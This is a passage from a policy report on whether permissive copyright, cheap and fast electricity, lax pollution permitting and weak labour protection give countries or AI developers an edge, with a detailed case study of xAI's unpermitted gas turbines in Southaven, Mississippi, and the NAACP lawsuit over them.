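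But training data can be essential without giving anyone a lead. Any developer with enough money can train in the country whose law suits it best, so most leading developers have had much the same public text to work with. The differences between them must come from data that isn't public or from something other than data.

The British assessment also puts the market for training data at about 1 per cent of global AI investment in 2024, £2.2 billion out of £197 billion, and concludes that data is not the main cost. That figure is low partly because developers took most of their data without paying. If American courts rejected fair use, a developer that had to buy five million books at the price in the Anthropic settlement would owe $15 billion. The settlement was for pirated books, so an ordinary licence might cost much less. Even so, the cost could be high enough to matter, and American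 companies might then train in Japan or Singapore instead, though they would still own the models.

### What a few countries can prove

The British assessment cites several studies that compare more countries. One found that technology and hardware companies spend 5.25 per cent more on research in countries with fair use than in countries with more restrictive copyright. Others linked broader exceptions to more AI patents, more new AI organisations and more investment, although a technology trade association presented the investment study. These are all correlations. Few countries have fair use, and they include the United States, South Korea and Israel, which spend heavily on research for many other reasons. Causation could also run the other way, since large technology industries lobby for flexible copyright.

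Capital, talent and chips differ between countries at least as much as the law does. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, notes that the United States has the largest share of the world's AI production and venture capital, and that most countries can't match what the leading governments spend. She found that national policies to promote AI appear to help the countries that already have the largest technology companies. Permissive copyright may likewise help an existing industry somewhat but do very little where there isn't one, which is consistent with Japan's experience.

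Four countries are too few to separate at least four possible causes, so comparing them cannot show how much the law contributes. Japan does show that permissive law is not sufficient for leadership. China comes close to showing that it is not necessary either, because Chinese copyright law has no exception written for AI training and Chinese developers are the closest rivals to the American ones. However, loose enforcement in China may have had the same effect as an exception. Neither case rules out a modest benefit from permissive law, such as a few months saved or a few more start-ups.

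Stronger evidence would need a sudden change of law in one country while funding and access to chips stayed the same. Japan's 2019 reform comes closest, and a study could compare Japanese AI companies with similar South Korean ones before and after it. A final US ruling against fair use would be a stronger test because it would restrict the leading companies.

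## National electricity statistics: China, the United States and Europe

Developers in most countries can train on much the same public text, but a data centre must get its electricity locally. The "electron gap" that Lehane warned about could therefore give a country a more lasting lead than lax copyright law would, and official statistics can measure the gap.

The Chinese figures below come from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The American figures come from the US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States* and *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports the International Energy Agency's (IEA) figure for European consumption, and the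 figure for the EU's new capacity is a rough sum of industry counts. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. Capacity, in gigawatts (GW), is the most that power plants can produce at one moment.

| 2025 | China | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated | 10,575 TWh | 4,522 TWh, including small solar panels | About 2,600 TWh consumed |
| Capacity at the end of the year | 3,891 GW | 1,281 GW, excluding small solar panels | Under 1,500 GW |
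| Capacity added | About 540 GW | 53 GW | Roughly 80 GW, mostly solar |

China generated 10.6 trillion kWh of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. The ratio falls to 2.3 if the American total includes small solar panels. China has about four times as many people, so it generates much less per person.

The gap in new capacity has grown since 2024, when, by Lehane's figures, China added 429 GW and the United States 51 GW. The 2025 totals understate the gap in generating capacity, because the 53 GW that the United States added includes 15 GW of batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it, and the Chinese total leaves batteries out. However, about 314 GW of China's new capacity was solar, which produces nothing at night.

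Growth in output avoids both problems. Chinese generation rose by about 480 TWh in 2025, while American electricity sales rose by 83 TWh. The world's data centres used about 485 TWh that year, according to *The Race to Power AI* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*.

China's expansion has since slowed. Generating capacity reached 4,160 GW at the end of October 2026, according to National Energy Administration figures in Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦* (2026). That implies about 270 GW of new capacity in ten months, a third less than in the same months of 2025. Yew and Wen report that the government still plans to add 1,500 GW between 2026 and 2030.

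Very little of China's electricity goes to AI. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, reports that Chinese computing centres used about 170 TWh in 2025, or 1.6 per cent of national consumption. American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 per cent, according to the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The *Global Times* article also cites forecasts for 2030 of 800 TWh in China and 649 TWh in the United States. To reach these levels, China would need about 126 TWh more each year, a quarter of its electricity growth in 2025, and the United States about 76 TWh more, nearly all of its growth that year.

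### What power costs

China has no clear national advantage over the United States in electricity prices. IEA's *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage* finds that energy-intensive industry in the EU paid more than twice as much as in the United States in 2025 and about 50 per cent more than in China. Chinese industry therefore paid roughly a third more than American industry. bne IntelliNews' *China’s electricity consumption surpasses 10 trillion kWh for the first time* puts Chinese industrial prices at 8 to 11 cents per kWh, broadly in line with American prices. The American industrial average was 9.64 cents in August 2026, according to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026).

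China and the United States both have regions where electricity is cheap. In Zhongwei, a city in north-west China, a wind and solar project will supply data centres at 0.36 yuan (about 5 cents) per kWh, a saving of about 20 per cent, according to Global Neighbours. In the United States, customers of all kinds paid an average of 8.91 cents per kWh in North Dakota in August, compared with 29.02 cents in California.

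Prices vary as widely within the EU. According to Eurostat's *Non-household electricity prices fall further in 2026* (2026), mid-sized businesses paid an average of €0.18 per kWh in the first half of 2026, but €0.09 in Finland, €0.13 in Spain, €0.23 in Italy and €0.27 in Ireland. A 1 GW data centre uses more than 4,000 times as much electricity as the largest of these businesses, so it would negotiate its own price. Still, Ireland has the EU's highest price and one of its biggest concentrations of data centres, so cheap power can't have drawn them there.

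Strict climate policy explains part of the European price. Power plants in the EU must buy a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and permits averaged about €75 in 2025. A modern gas plant emits about 0.37 tonnes per megawatt-hour (MWh), so permits add about $30 to the cost of each MWh. The average wholesale price in the EU was about $95 per MWh, roughly twice the American price. Permits can therefore account for up to $30 of the nearly $50 gap, but only in hours when a gas plant sets the price.

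Expensive imported gas explains much of the rest. After conflict in the Middle East cut off gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, EU wholesale electricity prices in the second quarter of 2026 were more than 30 per cent higher than a year earlier, while American prices barely moved, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*.

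### How long a connection takes

A large American data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, but upgrading the high-voltage lines that supply it often takes seven to ten years, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. Waits vary widely because there is no standard process for connecting large users. ChinaTalk's *Transmission Dominance with Chinese Characteristics* describes some data centres stuck for years and others connected so fast that they overwhelm the grid. New Kerala's *US AI Ambitions Stalled by Grid Delays* quotes American lawmakers saying that a connection can take "five years, sometimes ten years".

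In PJM, the grid region that covers 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, the average time from a power plant's application to its first commercial power rose from under two years in 2008 to more than eight in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). This often-quoted eight-year wait is for new power plants, not data centres. It affects data centres indirectly, because power plants stuck in the queue can't supply them.

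In Frankfurt, Amsterdam and Dublin, Europe's established data centre hubs, developers also wait for years, and in the worst cases for about ten.

China also has delays. Caixin Global (2026) reports that a data centre there takes eight months to build, while the substation that feeds it takes three to five years. Spare capacity makes this easier to manage. The energy analyst David Fishman told Fortune (2025) that China's reserve margin, the capacity it has beyond peak demand, has never dropped below 80 to 100 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent in American regional grids. The margin is smaller without wind and solar, but China's other plants have a capacity of about 2,050 GW, still over a third more than the record demand of about 1,500 GW in July 2025.

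### A cent against a month

A 1 GW site running at full load uses 8.76 billion kWh a year. One extra cent per kWh therefore costs it $87.6 million a year, or $438 million over five years.

Delaying a data centre costs far more than a small difference in electricity price. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate as a $500 billion project for 10 GW, or $50 billion per GW. Most of that pays for chips, which lose their value within about five years. Spread over 60 months, $50 billion comes to $833 million a month. Delaying 1 GW by a month therefore costs as much as paying one cent more per kilowatt-hour for nine and a half years.

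The next table converts price differences into delays. It uses the American industrial average of 9.64 cents as the baseline and assumes that the ratios the IEA found for heavy industry also hold for data centres.

| Comparison with the American average | Difference per kWh | Cost or saving for 1 GW over five years | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cent dearer | 1 cent | $0.4 billion | About 16 days |
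| China, heavy industry | About 3 cents dearer | $1.4 billion | Under 2 months |
| Zhongwei | About 4.5 cents cheaper | $2 billion | Over 2 months |
| EU, heavy industry | About 10 cents dearer | $4.2 billion | About 5 months |

So a European site that paid double the American price would still come out ahead if it opened six months earlier.

The calculation assumes that the chips sit idle during the delay. A developer that expects the delay may lose less by buying them later or putting them in another building. Scaled up to 1 GW, the cost of delay estimated in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* is about $420 million a month, half the figure above. Using this lower estimate would double each delay in the table. Even so, the price gap between Europe and the United States would equal the cost of a ten-month delay, and American developers can wait years for a connection.

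At the American industrial price, a 1 GW data centre spends $4.2 billion on power over five years, less than a tenth of what it cost to build. An expert interviewed by Caixin Global (2026) estimates that an AI model uses 0.1 to 0.3 kWh to generate a million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. That much power costs 1 to 3 cents in the United States, while developers charge from tens of cents to tens of dollars for a million tokens. These figures cast doubt on the claim by the economist Xie (2026), in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*, that electricity is the main cost of AI services and that its price will decide the race. Xie's argument would be stronger if chips became much cheaper or lasted much longer.

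The comparison suggests that slow decisions hurt developers more than strict standards do. If a rule raised a site's power price by one cent but officials approved the site a month sooner, the developer would gain about $400 million. For this reason, the Carnegie Endowment recommends that governments offer faster reviews to data centres that use clean energy or invest in the grid. The value of an earlier start also explains why a developer might be tempted to run its own gas turbines before it has a permit.

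### How much of China's lead comes from tolerance

Coal pollution is the most obvious area where lax environmental rules might give China an advantage. Thermal plants, most of which burn coal, generated 60 per cent of China's electricity in 2025. Fossil fuels generated 58 per cent of American electricity, but most of that was gas, which emits about half as much carbon dioxide as coal and far less soot. In 2025, 27 per cent of the 339 Chinese cities that the government monitors still missed its air quality standard.

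But China's recent growth in generation came from clean sources, not coal. Output from clean sources rose by about 535 TWh in 2025, more than total generation did, while thermal output fell by 0.7 per cent. In the United States coal burning rose that year, partly because federal policy helped slow the closure of old plants, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*. Since 2014 China has also required its coal plants to meet "ultra-low emission" limits on soot, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. Officials say nearly all of them now comply, though outsiders have trouble checking this.

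The financial benefit of China's tolerance of pollution is easiest to estimate for carbon dioxide. The IEA estimates, and Beijing Review acknowledges, that about 70 per cent of the electricity used by Chinese data centres comes from coal. That electricity would cost about 5 cents more per kWh if the coal plants had to pay the EU's carbon price. China has a carbon market but gives most permits away. For a 1 GW site, the difference is about $440 million a year. Over five years, that is worth as much as two to three months of delay. The United States has no national carbon price, and the same calculation for its mix of fuels gives about 3 cents per kWh. Low carbon costs therefore give both countries an advantage over Europe, but give China only a small advantage over the United States.

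The effects of land taking and weak public consultation are harder to measure. The Chinese state owns urban land and can requisition farmland, and residents have few ways to stop a power line. Al Jazeera's *China’s secret weapon in AI race with US* cites an economist who attributes China's speed partly to looser regulation and partly to its manufacturing base. American residents have more power to object, and community resistance blocked or delayed tens of billions of dollars' worth of data centre projects in 2025, according to research that Li cites. Some of those objections concern real harms, such as noise, water use and higher bills, so a government that ignores them is choosing to tolerate harm. However, much of China's new wind and solar capacity is in thinly populated deserts, where there are fewer residents to harm.

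State money and planning probably matter more. State Grid, China's main grid company, invested about 650 billion yuan ($91 billion) in 2025 and more than 2.85 trillion yuan over five years, according to China Daily (2026), a state newspaper. Global Times reports that by July 2026 China had 43 ultra-high-voltage lines, which carry power over long distances with small losses. ChinaTalk reports that the United States spends over 90 per cent of its transmission money on short, low-voltage projects and has no central buyer that could run a comparable programme.

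The Chinese state also builds more power plants than the market needs. Plants ran for an average of 2,406 hours in the first ten months of 2026, 214 fewer than a year earlier. Part of the fall reflects the growing share of solar, but private investors would still hesitate to build so much if their plants sold less and less. Rigzone's *China Industrial Hubs to Trim Power Prices* reports that contract prices for 2026 fell by 17 per cent in Jiangsu and 5 per cent in Guangdong, two industrial provinces, which probably squeezes suppliers' profits. The plants' owners, many of them state companies, bear that cost.

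If Beijing consulted residents properly and charged for carbon but kept spending as much, China would still build most of its solar farms and long-distance power lines, though some would take longer. On this evidence, lax rules account for a minor part of China's lead in new supply and perhaps a larger part of its lead in speed, though nobody has measured that part.

### Chinese environmental rules for data centres

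China regulates data centres more tightly than the United States in some respects. In July 2024 its economic planning agency and three other government bodies set limits on power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and other overheads add 20 per cent. The limit was 1.25 for large new data centres and 1.2 for those in designated computing hubs. New data centres in the hubs also had to get more than 80 per cent of their electricity from green sources by the end of 2025. The United States has no comparable federal limits. Germany's 2023 efficiency law also set a limit of 1.2 for data centres that open from July 2026.

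The efficiency limit is the kind of rule Porter and van der Linde described, because it also cuts a site's electricity bill.

A data centre can meet the 80 per cent green-power quota with certificates from a distant wind farm while its local grid burns coal. This helps to explain why the IEA estimates that coal supplies 70 per cent of the electricity used by China's data centres. The quota also covers only new sites in the hubs. Even in Zhongwei, green sources supplied only a little over 65 per cent of the computing park's electricity by 2025.

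Some rules serve industrial policy as much as the environment. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Beijing steers data centres to the west to use wind and solar power the grid would otherwise waste. In May 2026 China opened its first large renewable project with a dedicated line to a data centre, in Ningxia, the region that includes Zhongwei. Western sites respond more slowly, however, because they are far from most customers.

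### Why China still trails in compute

China has abundant power but less compute than the United States. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the world's known AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) argues that American companies have chips and money but can't connect their chips to enough power, while China has the power but not enough advanced chips. China is short of these chips because the US government has restricted sales of the best ones, and of the machines needed to make them, since October 2022.

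Cheap power can partly make up for less efficient chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, launched in 2025, links 384 Chinese chips into a system that does about 1.7 times as much computing as a leading Nvidia rack of the time but draws nearly four times the power. Each calculation therefore uses about 2.3 times as much electricity. Work that takes the Nvidia rack one kilowatt-hour costs 9.64 cents in electricity at the American average price, and about 12 cents on Huawei's system at Zhongwei's price, so cheap power offsets most of the inefficiency. It doesn't help companies that can't get chips. China also underuses the chips it has, and Caixin Global puts the utilisation of its AI processors below 30 per cent.

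The opposing argument is that power will become the scarcer input. Yew and Wen cite Elon Musk's prediction that China will eventually "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, partly because it adds generating capacity so much faster. PJM's most recent auction for guaranteed future supply cleared at the highest price allowed and still fell 6 GW short of what the region needs for reliability. If Chinese chipmakers catch up, or Washington relaxes its controls, China's current spare generating capacity could give it a lead in computing power within a few years.

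People support this case with an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited by Li, that American grid operators will serve only about 28 per cent of more than 1,000 GW of requests from data centres. The estimate is less alarming than it looks, because most of the requests must be speculative or duplicates, as developers apply in several places and build in one. Even 280 GW running all year would use about 2,450 TWh, nearly four times the Berkeley laboratory's forecast for all American data centres in 2030.

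American supply is also growing faster. Developers plan to add 86 GW in 2026, and at typical running rates the solar, wind and gas plants among them would produce roughly 160 TWh a year, twice the 76 TWh by which data centre demand needs to grow. Developers rarely finish everything they plan, and solar plants can't power a data centre at night without batteries. The American shortage is therefore mainly of firm power and power lines in particular places. Companies can get around it by generating their own power, as Amazon is reportedly doing with a 7.65 GW gas plant in Texas, or by building abroad.

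## Court records and site studies: power plants built ahead of permits

A company that generates its own electricity can avoid the long wait for a grid connection, but in the United States a large gas plant still needs an air permit. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, ran gas turbines without one at two sites near Memphis, Tennessee. The lawsuit over the second site has made emails, photographs and emission figures public, so this is the best-documented case of an AI developer saving time because governments tolerated pollution. Most of the documents come from xAI's opponents, and no court has yet made a final ruling on whether the company broke the law.

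### From Memphis to Southaven

xAI opened its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, in an empty appliance factory in 2024, and says it got the site running in 122 days. The local grid couldn't supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity that opposes the project, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs and put their capacity at about 420 megawatts (MW). The county health department's position was that turbines staying for less than a year did not need its permission.

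People in Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood nearby, campaigned against the turbines. In July 2025 the county gave xAI a permit for 15 of them and required pollution controls. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, appealed against the permit. In December the county's air pollution board voted six to one to dismiss the appeal as moot, according to *Primary documents*, an anonymous online compilation.

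By then xAI had repeated the approach in Mississippi. In July 2025 its subsidiary MZX Tech bought land in Southaven, about a mile from xAI's second data centre, Colossus 2, in Tennessee. On 25 July xAI told Mississippi's environmental regulator that it planned to install turbines there. Four days later the regulator replied, in a two-paragraph letter, that the turbines needed no permit. It considered them "mobile", because each would stay on a trailer, and "temporary", because each would leave within 12 months.

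The first three turbines were on site by 1 August. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) includes emails in which xAI's consultants told the regulator about each expansion. The planned number rose from 16 in mid-August to 18 by 10 September and 27 by 18 December. The 27 turbines could generate at least 495 MW, enough for 400,000 homes, according to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). An aerial photograph from April 2026 showed 33 turbines. Court filings put the number at 57 by June, according to a *Mississippi Today* report cited in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

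### What an air permit requires

Under the Clean Air Act, a new gas plant like the one at Southaven counts as a major source if it could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant in a year. The company must get a permit before it starts building:

1. The company calculates the most the plant could emit and applies to the state.
2. It models how the pollution will spread, and must show that the plant won't push the air past national limits.
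3. The state sets an emission limit based on the best available control technology, taking cost and energy use into account.
4. The public can read the application and comment.
5. Once it has the permit, the company builds the plant, certifies that it matches the permit and monitors emissions for as long as it runs.

Mississippi also requires permits for smaller sources unless they are on a list of 15 exemptions, such as equipment for preparing food in shops. The list includes mobile sources but not temporary ones. If a plant moves from place to place, the state can issue one permit covering several sites.

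The best way to control nitrogen oxides from a gas turbine is usually selective catalytic reduction, which adds ammonia to the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst, turning the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported in 2019 that these systems are often designed to remove more than 90 per cent of them. In spring 2026, only the 14 smallest turbines at Southaven had these systems. The larger ones used water injection, which cools the flame so that less nitrogen oxide forms, but reduces emissions by less than catalytic reduction does.

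### What skipping the permit saved

The law gives a state up to a year to decide on a complete application. The permit for a different, permanent set of turbines at Southaven took 201 days. xAI's MZX Tech applied on 22 August 2025, revised its application in January and received the permit on 11 March 2026.

If xAI had waited for that permit, it could not have started building until March. Its consultants reported that the first 18 turbines, with a capacity of about 400 MW, were running by 5 November. The company therefore had power at least four months before it could legally have started construction, plus however long construction would have taken. A month's delay costs a 1-gigawatt site $420 million to $830 million, so for about 400 MW those four months were worth roughly $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion, if the turbines ran near full power and the chips would otherwise have sat idle. A thermal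 camera found at least nine of the 18 turbines running on 31 October, so the true figure may be lower.

By not waiting for the permit, xAI mostly gained time, since the permit did not require it to give up gas. The permanent plant will have 41 turbines with a capacity of about 1,200 MW, more than twice that of the 27 temporary ones. It could emit only about 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, less than a quarter as much as the temporary turbines and about a tenth as much per megawatt.

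The possible fines are small compared with that gain. The NAACP is asking for penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A single continuing violation would cost up to $45 million a year, which is what a 400 MW site would lose from four to eight days of delay. If a court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the total could exceed $1 billion a year, but a judge has discretion to set it far lower. An order to switch off the turbines would probably worry xAI more. The NAACP argues in its brief that without such an order, companies will build first and hope to "pay a penalty" later.

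### How much pollution, and what it costs

The NAACP calculates that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, as well as 180 tons of fine soot, 580 tons of carbon monoxide and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help to form ozone and more soot. For the 33 turbines on site in April, the figure for nitrogen oxides rises to 2,508 tons. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a later allegation of more than 5,000 tons, with 47 tons of formaldehyde. (SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in early 2026.)

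All these figures are the turbines' potential emissions, not measured ones. The NAACP calls the Southaven plant by far the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in the 11-county Memphis area, because the next largest emitted 743 tons in the latest reporting year. This compares Southaven's potential emissions with the other source's actual emissions, but Southaven would still rank first if it emitted only half its potential.

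The area's air was already polluted. Monitors in the county around Southaven have recorded ozone above the federal standard for several years, although the county officially meets it. In MZX Tech's own modelling, pollution from even the cleaner permanent plant would exceed the "significant impact levels" used in permitting as far as 20 kilometres away. Officials use these levels to decide whether a plant needs closer study, and they do not mark the point at which air becomes unsafe.

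Measurements of air pollution near the first Memphis site are mixed. In tests that the city commissioned in June 2025, contractors found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but they did not test for ozone. Researchers at the University of Tennessee, working with *Time* magazine, used satellite data and found that peak nitrogen dioxide near the site had risen by 79 per cent since xAI arrived. Peak levels are a poor guide to residents' exposure over a year, and other sources could have contributed to the rise.

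Neighbours also describe harm from noise, which emission figures don't measure. One nurse who lived less than a mile from the Southaven plant wore earplugs at night and later moved away. Residents have filed a proposed class action over the noise, and xAI and SpaceX are asking the court to throw out several of its claims, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

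*The Unpaid Toll* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the health cost of data centres in general. It adds up the pollution from the power plants that supply data centres, from backup generators and from making the chips. It then uses an EPA model that follows pollution from county to county, predicts the extra illness and early deaths, and puts a price on each. It estimates that if demand grows fast, the cost for American data centres could exceed $20 billion a year by 2030. Most of this is the value US agencies place on avoiding an early death, not medical bills.

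The result depends heavily on how much the equipment runs. For backup generators in Virginia, Han and colleagues estimated a cost of $220 million to $300 million a year if the generators emitted a tenth of what their permits allowed, and ten times that if they emitted the full amount.

In 2018, the EPA published average damage estimates of about $6,000 to $14,000 for each ton of nitrogen oxides from power plants and about $150,000 to $350,000 for each ton of fine soot. At those values, the 27 turbines in Southaven would do roughly $40 million to $90 million of harm a year at full output. The estimate leaves out formaldehyde, ozone and noise, and local conditions could raise or lower it.

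Over four months the harm comes to between $13 million and $30 million, while xAI gained at least $700 million. The company could have paid for the harm many times over, but nobody made it do so. This large gap is a reason to speed up permits or charge developers for pollution, rather than leave neighbours to bear the harm.

Federal rule-makers no longer make this comparison. When the EPA issued new standards for gas turbines in January 2026, it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting soot and ozone.

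### What xAI gained on its rivals

xAI built unusually fast. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that the company had installed 200 MW of cooling at Colossus 2 in six months, a step that took OpenAI's partners 15 months at their site in Abilene, Texas. That site also has its own gas plant, but its developer went through the Texas permit process.

Relying on the grid did not always mean finishing later. Amazon built a data centre for Anthropic in Indiana that draws on the local utility, and in October 2025 it reported that nearly 500,000 of its chips were running there. The following month, Epoch AI forecast that the Indiana site would reach a gigawatt in January 2026, xAI's Colossus 2 in February and Abilene in July. Amazon had started about a year before xAI, so xAI still built faster. But the forecast suggests that developers who secure grid power early can keep up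 without unpermitted turbines.

Only part of xAI's speed came from regulators letting it build before it had a permit. It also moved into existing buildings and spent heavily. Generating its own power saved more time than not waiting for the permit, since a grid connection can take years and the permit took 201 days. Under a rule that allowed on-site gas generation but required the permit first, xAI would still have saved most of that time.

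Extra computing power brought xAI only brief leads in model quality. In July 2025 Grok 4 took first place on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook it about four weeks later. For one day that November, Grok 4.1 led a popular ranking based on users' votes, until Google released Gemini 3. In December 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

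Those three companies are also American, so xAI's gain on them added little to the country's lead over China. The extra 495 MW of capacity did add to total American compute, but it equals only about 2 per cent of the average power that American data centres used in 2024. The national effect could be larger if many developers did the same.

### The exemption in court

The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech in April 2026, asking the court to stop the turbines until the companies had permits and proper controls. The Clean Air Act allows private groups to bring such "citizen suits" against polluters when officials have not acted.

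The case depends largely on whether a turbine on a trailer counts as mobile. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, the plaintiffs argue that these turbines weigh more than 200,000 pounds each and are about as long as two semi-trailers end to end. xAI set them on concrete pads and connected them to gas, water and power lines. The EPA's January standards treat a turbine as stationary if it can't propel itself, even if it is mounted on a vehicle so that it can be moved. The agency said it had historically treated portable turbines this way. But it set a looser nitrogen oxide limit for turbines that stay at a site for no more than two years.

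xAI kept running the turbines after the EPA published the rule. A news crew filmed them with a thermal camera nearly two weeks later, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*. Earthjustice is one of the two legal groups representing the NAACP. xAI's defence is that Mississippi had told it in writing that it needed no permit. In a July filing, which MLex's *XAI files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026) summarises, the company accused the NAACP of interfering with decisions that Congress had left to government bodies.

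In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argues that the Constitution gives the power to enforce federal law to the executive branch, so a private group can't seek penalties payable to the Treasury against the government's wishes. The group was trying to enforce an EPA rule that undercut xAI's exemption, but the EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, formally backed the request in July, as Kanu and Wittenberg (2026) report in *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*.

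### The national-security argument

The department's case rests on a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who calls keeping Grok available "a matter of paramount national security". He says it is one of only four advanced proprietary models that can support national security work, and one of three suitable for critical operations on secret and top-secret networks. In a recent military operation, he says, Grok helped American forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. He warns that many military tools would work less well if xAI ran short of power or spare computing capacity. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, said that closing the turbines would hurt the state's economy. In October xAI told an appeals court that the military relied on Grok for targeting in an ongoing conflict.

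The plaintiffs reply that this would put the government's friends above the law. Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's Company, xAI* says the department wants to let the company break the law "solely because the Trump administration says so". In its earlier brief, the NAACP argued that Congress had already weighed cost against clean air when it wrote the Act, and that permits and controls are a normal cost of doing business.

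Stanley's evidence shows that the military uses Grok, but it is much weaker on whether the military needs these particular turbines. The passages the department quotes do not explain why military work could not run at Colossus 1, which has a permit, or on another company's computers. They also do not explain why the larger turbines could not have had the controls the smaller ones already had. The department told the court that judges should not review its reasons, so nobody has tested them.

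The Clean Air Act already offers a narrower remedy for such a conflict, at least for toxic pollutants such as formaldehyde. The president can exempt a plant for up to two years if national security requires it and the technology to comply is not available. The second condition would be hard to meet at Southaven, because some of the turbines there already had catalysts that remove formaldehyde.

### What the judge decided

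On 19 October 2026 Judge Debra Brown let the EPA join the case but held that the Act gives the government no power to end the suit (The Dispute Index, *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit*, 2026). The appeals court had refused to pause the case. Four days after Brown's ruling, the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the judge to declare that the suit can't continue over the government's objection (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

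On 30 October Judge Brown also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the suit. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan and that citizen suits are constitutional because plaintiffs sue on their own behalf. She found that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view that no permit was needed, but that this view did not bind the court (Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). This is the latest ruling that Earthjustice lists. It removes xAI's main defence but does not settle whether the company is liable or how much it would have to pay. Neither October ruling ordered xAI to switch anything off.

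### Whether the tolerance will last

By the end of October, the authorities had tolerated xAI's turbines in Southaven for 15 months. In that time xAI brought in dozens more and got a permit for their replacements. If it loses in court, it may face a fine far smaller than what it earned over that period. Other developers could reasonably conclude that building before getting a permit is profitable, provided the state and federal governments both support them.

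That calculation depends on whether citizen suits remain available. Fortune (2026) reports that legal experts see four pending federal cases as a chance for opponents of these suits to challenge them before a Supreme Court that may be sympathetic. Without them, only governments could enforce the Act, and enforcement might change with each election, which would be awkward for a company whose power plant has to run for decades.

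Local residents have had more success stopping data centres before construction than closing them afterwards. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centres, found that opponents blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted 142 opposition groups in 24 states. The news site Heatmap found that developers cancelled at least 25 projects in 2025 after local opposition, four times as many as in 2024. Some of those projects may have had other problems too, and developers often move a cancelled project elsewhere.

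Opponents complain mostly about electricity bills, water, noise and farmland, and much less about tolerance of air pollution. They don't always win. Nobody spoke in favour of Southaven's permanent turbines at the public hearing in February 2026, but the state's permit board approved them unanimously three weeks later, according to *Primary documents*.

Some local governments have temporarily stopped approving data centres. St Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025, and several counties in Georgia imposed their own. By February 2026 legislators in at least six states, including New York, Virginia and Georgia, had proposed statewide pauses. In April Maine's legislature became the first to pass one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

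Data centres have also become an election issue. In November 2025 Democrats won two seats on the Georgia commission that regulates electricity prices, after a campaign about rising bills in which data centres were a major topic. In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, John McAuliff won a seat in the state legislature after campaigning against their spread. Both elections took place on a good night for Democrats generally, so it is hard to say how many votes the issue changed.

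A backlash could delay developers as a group more than permits do. A one-year moratorium holds up every new project in the area, including those whose owners would have followed the rules, and lasts almost twice as long as the 201 days xAI's permit took.

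## Labour studies: data work, long hours and job protection

Governments can also be lax about how employers treat the people who build AI. Leaving data workers unprotected may make training data cheaper, allowing very long working weeks may speed up research, and making dismissal cheap may lead companies to take on riskier projects.

### What data workers do and earn

Data workers label, rate and filter material so that developers can train AI models on it. CBS News describes Kenyans who spent eight hours a day drawing boxes around objects in photos and videos. Others mark pedestrians for driverless cars or circle abnormalities in medical scans. *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* (Rojas, 2025) reports that people must sort and annotate thousands of crime scene images before a model can write an autopsy report. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* describes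 a Kenyan, Michael Geoffrey Asia, who annotated pornography for eight hours a day and then started a second job, exchanging sexual messages with lonely people while posing as a chatbot.

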